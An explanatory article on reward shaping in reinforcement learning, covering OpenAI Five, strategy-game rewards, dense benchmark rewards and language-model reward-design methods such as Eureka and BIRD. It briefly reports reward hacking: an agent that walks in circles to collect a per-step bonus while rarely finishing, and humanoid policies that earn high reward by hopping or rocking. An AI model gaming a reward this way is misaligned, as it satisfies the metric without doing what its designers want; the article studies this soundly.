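The rarity of hits is a weaker reason for shaping than it seems, because the team also made hits more common without changing the reward. For the policies that specialised in shooting, the team started every episode with one plane in firing position and gave both planes ten times their normal health.

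No agent in the paper learned from damage alone. The closest comparison is between selectors, policies that choose which of three already trained policies flies the plane. One selector's reward was based only on hits scored and taken, while the others' rewards also included terms for pointing at the opponent and staying above a minimum altitude.

| Agent | Extra terms in the selector's reward | Wins minus losses in 300 games |
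|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 91 |
| 8 | Yes | 98 |
| 7 | Yes | 111 |
| 9a and 9b | Yes | 116 and 134 |
| 11a and 11b | Yes | 119 and 126 |

Agent 10 had the lowest score but still won 150 games and lost 59. Its score was seven below agent 8's, while the scores of agents 9a and 9b, which differed by one day of training, were 18 apart. The extra terms may have helped a little. However, all these selectors relied on shaped low-level policies, so the comparison doesn't test whether an agent can learn the whole task from hits.

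A slow simulator also makes shaping take longer, because designers usually have to revise the reward and train again. Pope and colleagues kept revising theirs after experts had watched recordings of the agent. If shaping cuts a four-week run to two weeks but takes three attempts to get right, the designer has spent six weeks instead of four.

### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five was a program that played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. It learned by playing against itself for ten months and beat the world champions in April 2019. The goal was to win, but the reward also included signals such as characters dying and resources collected (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Team members chose these signals at the start from their knowledge of the game and changed them only slightly later. Berner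 and colleagues describe the signals as important for successful training.

Exploration can't have been the main problem, because every self-play game has a winner. Credit assignment was much harder. A 45-minute game has about 20,000 steps, compared with about 150 moves in Go, and ends in a single win or loss.

Discounting further reduced how much the final result counted during the opening. OpenAI raised γ during training from 0.998, which halves the value of a reward every 46 seconds, to 0.9997, which halves it every five minutes. A win 45 minutes away counts for about 1/500 of its full value at the higher setting and practically nothing at the lower one. With either setting, the agent needed some earlier reward to learn how to play the opening.

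Many people doubted that a program could learn such a game from results alone. When OpenAI presented an earlier bot for the one-on-one version, Irpan assumed in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot* (2017) that its reward was shaped, and thought that a win-or-loss reward "barely kisses the realm of possibility". OpenAI later trained a one-on-one agent with only a win-or-loss reward. It learned about ten times more slowly than with shaping and ended up weaker than the best shaped bot, but it reached the level of a semi-professional player.

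Shaping was therefore not essential in the one-on-one game, but it saved a great deal of time. If training for the five-player game had slowed by the same factor, it would have taken more than eight years instead of ten months. That is a good reason to shape even when the agent could learn without it.

The Dota team also subtracted the opposing team's reward from each team's own. The rewards in a smaller strategy game, described in *Gym-μRTS* (2021), show why this matters. The agent gets 10 for winning, 1 for each resource it harvests, 1 for each valid attack and 4 for each combat unit it builds, so eleven harvested resources are worth more than a win. The researchers set these weights by hand with very little tuning, and acknowledge that an agent can earn more from other rewarded behaviour than from winning. They kept the reward for winning small because large rewards sometimes seem to disrupt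 learning.

If two equal players each harvest 20 resources, a reward of 1 per resource gives them 20 each, but subtracting the opponent's reward leaves each with 0. Subtraction removes the players' shared incentive to prolong the game, but a player who harvests faster than its opponent still has one, because its lead keeps growing until it wins.

### Early signs of progress

With a sparse reward, a designer may watch a flat learning curve for days. In their 2026 study of potentials from vision-language models, Müller and Kudenko trained SAC on simulated robot tasks. The sparse-reward runs that reached the goal by chance soon learned the best policy, but many others never reached it. Before the first success, a designer can't tell from the return which kind of run they are watching.

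A dense reward gives the designer a training curve that starts moving at once, even if the agent isn't getting closer to success. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Its reward, written by a language model, included 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles, collecting a high return while completing the task only about 5% of the time.

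A designer who wants early feedback can measure progress without rewarding it. In the key-and-door task, the program can record how often the agent picks up the key and opens the door. A rising count shows that the agent is getting further, and the optimal policy stays the same because the agent receives no reward for either event.

### What the success test leaves out

A success test often ignores something the designer wants, such as smooth movement. Adding a reward term for it corrects the task, but in the code the term looks just like shaping.

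*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* offers a way to separate outcomes that matter in themselves from guidance that helps the agent learn. The designer lists everything the agent should do and asks why each item matters, then asks the same about each answer until reaching outcomes that matter in themselves. A driver avoids traffic to save time, so the reward should include trip time but not traffic. Driving smoothly matters because passengers dislike being thrown about, so the reward should also include their discomfort. The designer adds guidance only if the resulting reward is too hard to learn from.

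The table applies this question to rewards from three robot benchmarks: HumanoidBench, where a simulated humanoid walks or crawls; Hopper, a one-legged robot; and Assistax, where a robot arm cares for a patient. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* lists the terms, and the sorting is based on the reasons given here.

| Term | Why a designer would include it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Forward speed close to 1 m/s (humanoid, walking) | It is the task | Task |
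| Upright, standing posture (humanoid, walking) | A robot that has fallen over can't walk | Guidance, unless posture itself matters |
| Low body, inside the tunnel (humanoid, crawling) | Otherwise the robot isn't crawling through the tunnel | Task |
| Low control effort (all three) | It saves energy and wear | Preference on a real robot |
| Bonus for each step without falling (Hopper) | It teaches balance before movement | Guidance |
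| Distance from tool to target (Assistax) | It leads the arm to the patient | Guidance |
| Contact force (Assistax) | Too much force hurts the patient | Preference |

When it is unclear whether a reward term is part of the goal or only guidance, the designer can ask whether they would still want it if the robot already did the task well without it. They would still want the contact force term but not the distance term, which is only guidance. The designer can drop guidance terms or turn them into a potential, which Jeon and colleagues found much easier to tune on their running humanoid. Some robots learn from success labels alone and need no guidance terms.

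Dense rewards can leave out preferences too. The benchmark study collected 67 HumanoidBench policies trained on rewards written by language models. Nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. Two simple policies that the researchers wrote by hand, one that hopped backwards and one that rocked in place, earned about as much. The benchmark's reward covers posture, speed and effort, but it doesn't require what most people would call walking or crawling. The raters were two of the study's authors, but they gave the lowest possible naturalness score in 70 of 73 ratings, so other raters would probably have agreed.

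### Benchmarks with dense rewards built in

Many designers use shaping without choosing to, because the reward they start from already contains it. Most practitioners in Booth and colleagues' survey started from someone else's reward function. All four benchmark suites in the reward-design study come with dense rewards.

Park and colleagues argue that such benchmarks make robot learning look easier than it is. Besides the humanoid and the robot hand, they tested a four-legged robot called Anymal. Its score in the unaided environment was −45 after training with every aid in place and −2,789 after training with a sparse reward. Anymal and the hand depended on the dense reward, while the humanoid kept more than two-thirds of its score without it. A designer who inherits a dense reward can't tell how much it matters without running the same test.

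Whether a task needs shaping also depends on the learning algorithm. Park and colleagues observe that robotics researchers usually leave the algorithm at its standard settings and adjust the environment until it works. In the reward-design study, the researchers deliberately used a modest version of PPO for Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, because a stronger algorithm solves several of the ten tasks under almost any reasonable reward. That choice makes sense for comparing rewards, but a designer who only wants the robot to work might do better to try a stronger algorithm before writing a more elaborate reward.

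### How language models write rewards

Since 2023, researchers have used language models to automate the trial and error of reward design. Eureka, the best-known method, works as follows:

1. Give a language model a description of the task and the source code of the environment, and ask it for several reward functions. The original method asked for 16 at a time.
2. Train a separate policy on each reward function.
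3. Score every policy by the task metric, and keep the reward function whose policy did best.
4. Show the language model that reward function, its score and how each of its terms changed during training. Ask for improved versions, and repeat from step 2.

Later methods change parts of this loop. REvolve keeps several groups of reward functions and combines their members, instead of building only on the current best. RF-Agent searches through a tree of past attempts. CARD saves training time by first checking whether a new reward function ranks successful trajectories above failed ones, much as a human designer can score good and bad trajectories by hand. RDA has no access to the task metric, so it uses a vision-language model to rate pictures of the robot's behaviour.

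Eureka's loop works best when people have already set up the rest of the environment. Park and colleagues used Eureka to design parts of the Anymal environment, where the human design scored 0.973. Eureka scored 0.986 when it designed only the reward, 0.967 when it designed only the robot's observations, and 0.196 when it designed both.

### Comparing the methods

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces a benchmark, BIRD, and uses it to compare six published reward-design methods under the same conditions on 21 robot tasks. Most methods trained 40 policies, eight in each of five rounds. REvolve did best on three of the four task suites and came second to RDA on the fourth, HumanoidBench. There were few clear differences among the others.

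The researchers then tested 30 individual design choices on nine tasks, and only four clearly helped:

- judging each reward function by the policy from the point in training when its own return was highest, instead of the final policy
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- ranking reward functions by task success
- letting the language model see the last four turns of the conversation

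Many of the more elaborate ideas, including several of the researchers' own, made little or no difference. Extra rounds also helped less and less, probably because the language model mostly adjusted the weights of existing terms. In a separate test limited to 16 reward functions, Eureka did as well on seven of ten tasks by writing them all at once as by revising them over several rounds. Revising worked better on three harder tasks.

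Over five rounds on Meta-World, the language models' reward functions moved slightly further from the ones people had written for the same tasks, and their similarity to those rewards was almost unrelated to how well the policies performed. Quite different rewards can evidently produce equally good policies, which makes it less likely that any particular set of shaping terms is essential.

Methods that use a vision-language model as judge may also stop improving once their policies are fairly good, because the judge's ratings no longer identify the best one. The ratings were least accurate on the best policies, where the average error was about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1.

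None of the methods compared in BIRD trains a policy on the success flag alone, so the results show which ways of writing a reward work better but not whether the tasks needed a new one. The flag was already available on Meta-World, since BIRD used it to score the policies.

### Language-model rewards against the sparse reward

Wang and colleagues did include the unshaped reward. They trained PPO on nine MiniGrid tasks for 3,000 episodes, with ten seeds for each kind of reward. In the revised condition, the language model received the results of short trial runs and could rewrite its reward function up to three times. The table gives the average success rate over the last 100 episodes.

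| Task | Sparse reward | Language model, first attempt | Language model, revised | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 5 × 5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
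| ObstructedMaze | 0.5% | 7.4% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| MultiRoom | 0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0% |

In the first three tasks, shaping did not help, and the language model's first attempt did worse than no shaping. The next four show why people shape anyway. On the larger DoorKey grid, shaping took the same kind of task from almost certain failure to almost certain success. In the last two tasks, none of the rewards made much difference.

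More training did not close the gap on the harder tasks. The revised condition used up to 1,500 extra episodes for its trial runs, so Wang and colleagues also trained on the sparse reward for 4,500 episodes. Success rose only to 4.7% on the larger DoorKey grid and 12.9% in KeyCorridor. Shaping therefore helped far more than 50% extra training did, although the agent might still have learned from the sparse reward with many more episodes.

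On Hopper, by contrast, where the benchmark's own reward is already dense, training longer on that reward worked better than revising it. The average return was 882 after 1,600 episodes on the original reward, compared with 525 for revised rewards with the same total number of episodes.

Most of the language model's failures were of two kinds. Some reward functions gave rewards at every step that outweighed the reward for finishing, as with the agent that walked in circles. For others, the model misread the environment's code, for example by mixing up the numbers that stand for actions. On the larger DoorKey grid, the choice of reward function explained an estimated 96% of the variation between runs, and the random seed used in training explained almost none, so the result of trying only one generated reward there depends mostly on whether the language model happened to write a good one.

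The revisions may account for less of the improvement than they appear to in the table. When the language model was given only the success rate and average return, its revised rewards reached 11.5% in KeyCorridor, about the same as no shaping. Adding a fixed list of common mistakes to the prompt raised this to 70.7%. In another test, three language models received the same list and a full description of the environment before their first attempt. Claude Opus 5's first rewards reached 91.1% on the larger DoorKey grid and 84.2% in KeyCorridor. Revision raised both to 99.9%, but none of the six comparisons between first and revised rewards was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

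### Potentials from a model that is often wrong

Müller and Kudenko's method limits the damage a language model can do, because it uses the model's judgements only to build a potential. They compared the learned potential with a sparse-reward baseline on all seven of their tasks, with five runs each. The baseline's average return was low because so many runs never reached the goal, and the learned potential improved on it in every task.

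The vision-language model was surprisingly inaccurate at choosing which of two images was closer to the goal. Always choosing the first image would have been right 49.5% of the time. When the model chose one, it was right 60% to 75% of the time on the three kitchen tasks, but only 48% to 59% of the time on the four Meta-World tasks, where it chose the second image at least 80% of the time.

Müller and Kudenko tested how much accuracy matters by replacing the model with labels of known accuracy on a door-opening task, with 20 runs per setting. Better labels led to faster learning. But even when every label was wrong, the agent overtook the sparse baseline after a slower start. A potential that points away from the goal can't guide the agent there, so some of the gain must have another cause. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the potential made the agent explore more efficiently.

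If so, a designer might get part of the benefit without a vision-language model. A potential with random values would be a useful control. The baseline was ordinary SAC, so the experiment also does not show whether relabelling failed attempts or starting closer to the goal would have worked as well. The results are good evidence that these potentials beat a sparse reward alone, but much weaker evidence that they are necessary.

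### Letting the unshaped reward compete

The usual loop prompts a language model for a new reward function and keeps the best of what the model writes, so the unshaped reward isn't guaranteed to be among the candidates. On LavaGap, a search like this could return a worse reward than the one the designer already had.

Adding the unshaped reward to a search that trains 40 policies means training only one more. A fairer test would also train a single policy on the unshaped reward with as much computation as the whole search, because a designer who skipped the search could use all of that computation for training. If each policy in the search trains for a million steps, this run would take 40 million.

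Searches also favour rewards that produce early progress, because they keep training runs short to save computation. On Reacher, agents trained with the minimum-time reward learned most slowly but ended with the best policies, so a search with short runs would have rejected that reward. Human designers make the same mistake when they give up on a sparse reward after an afternoon.
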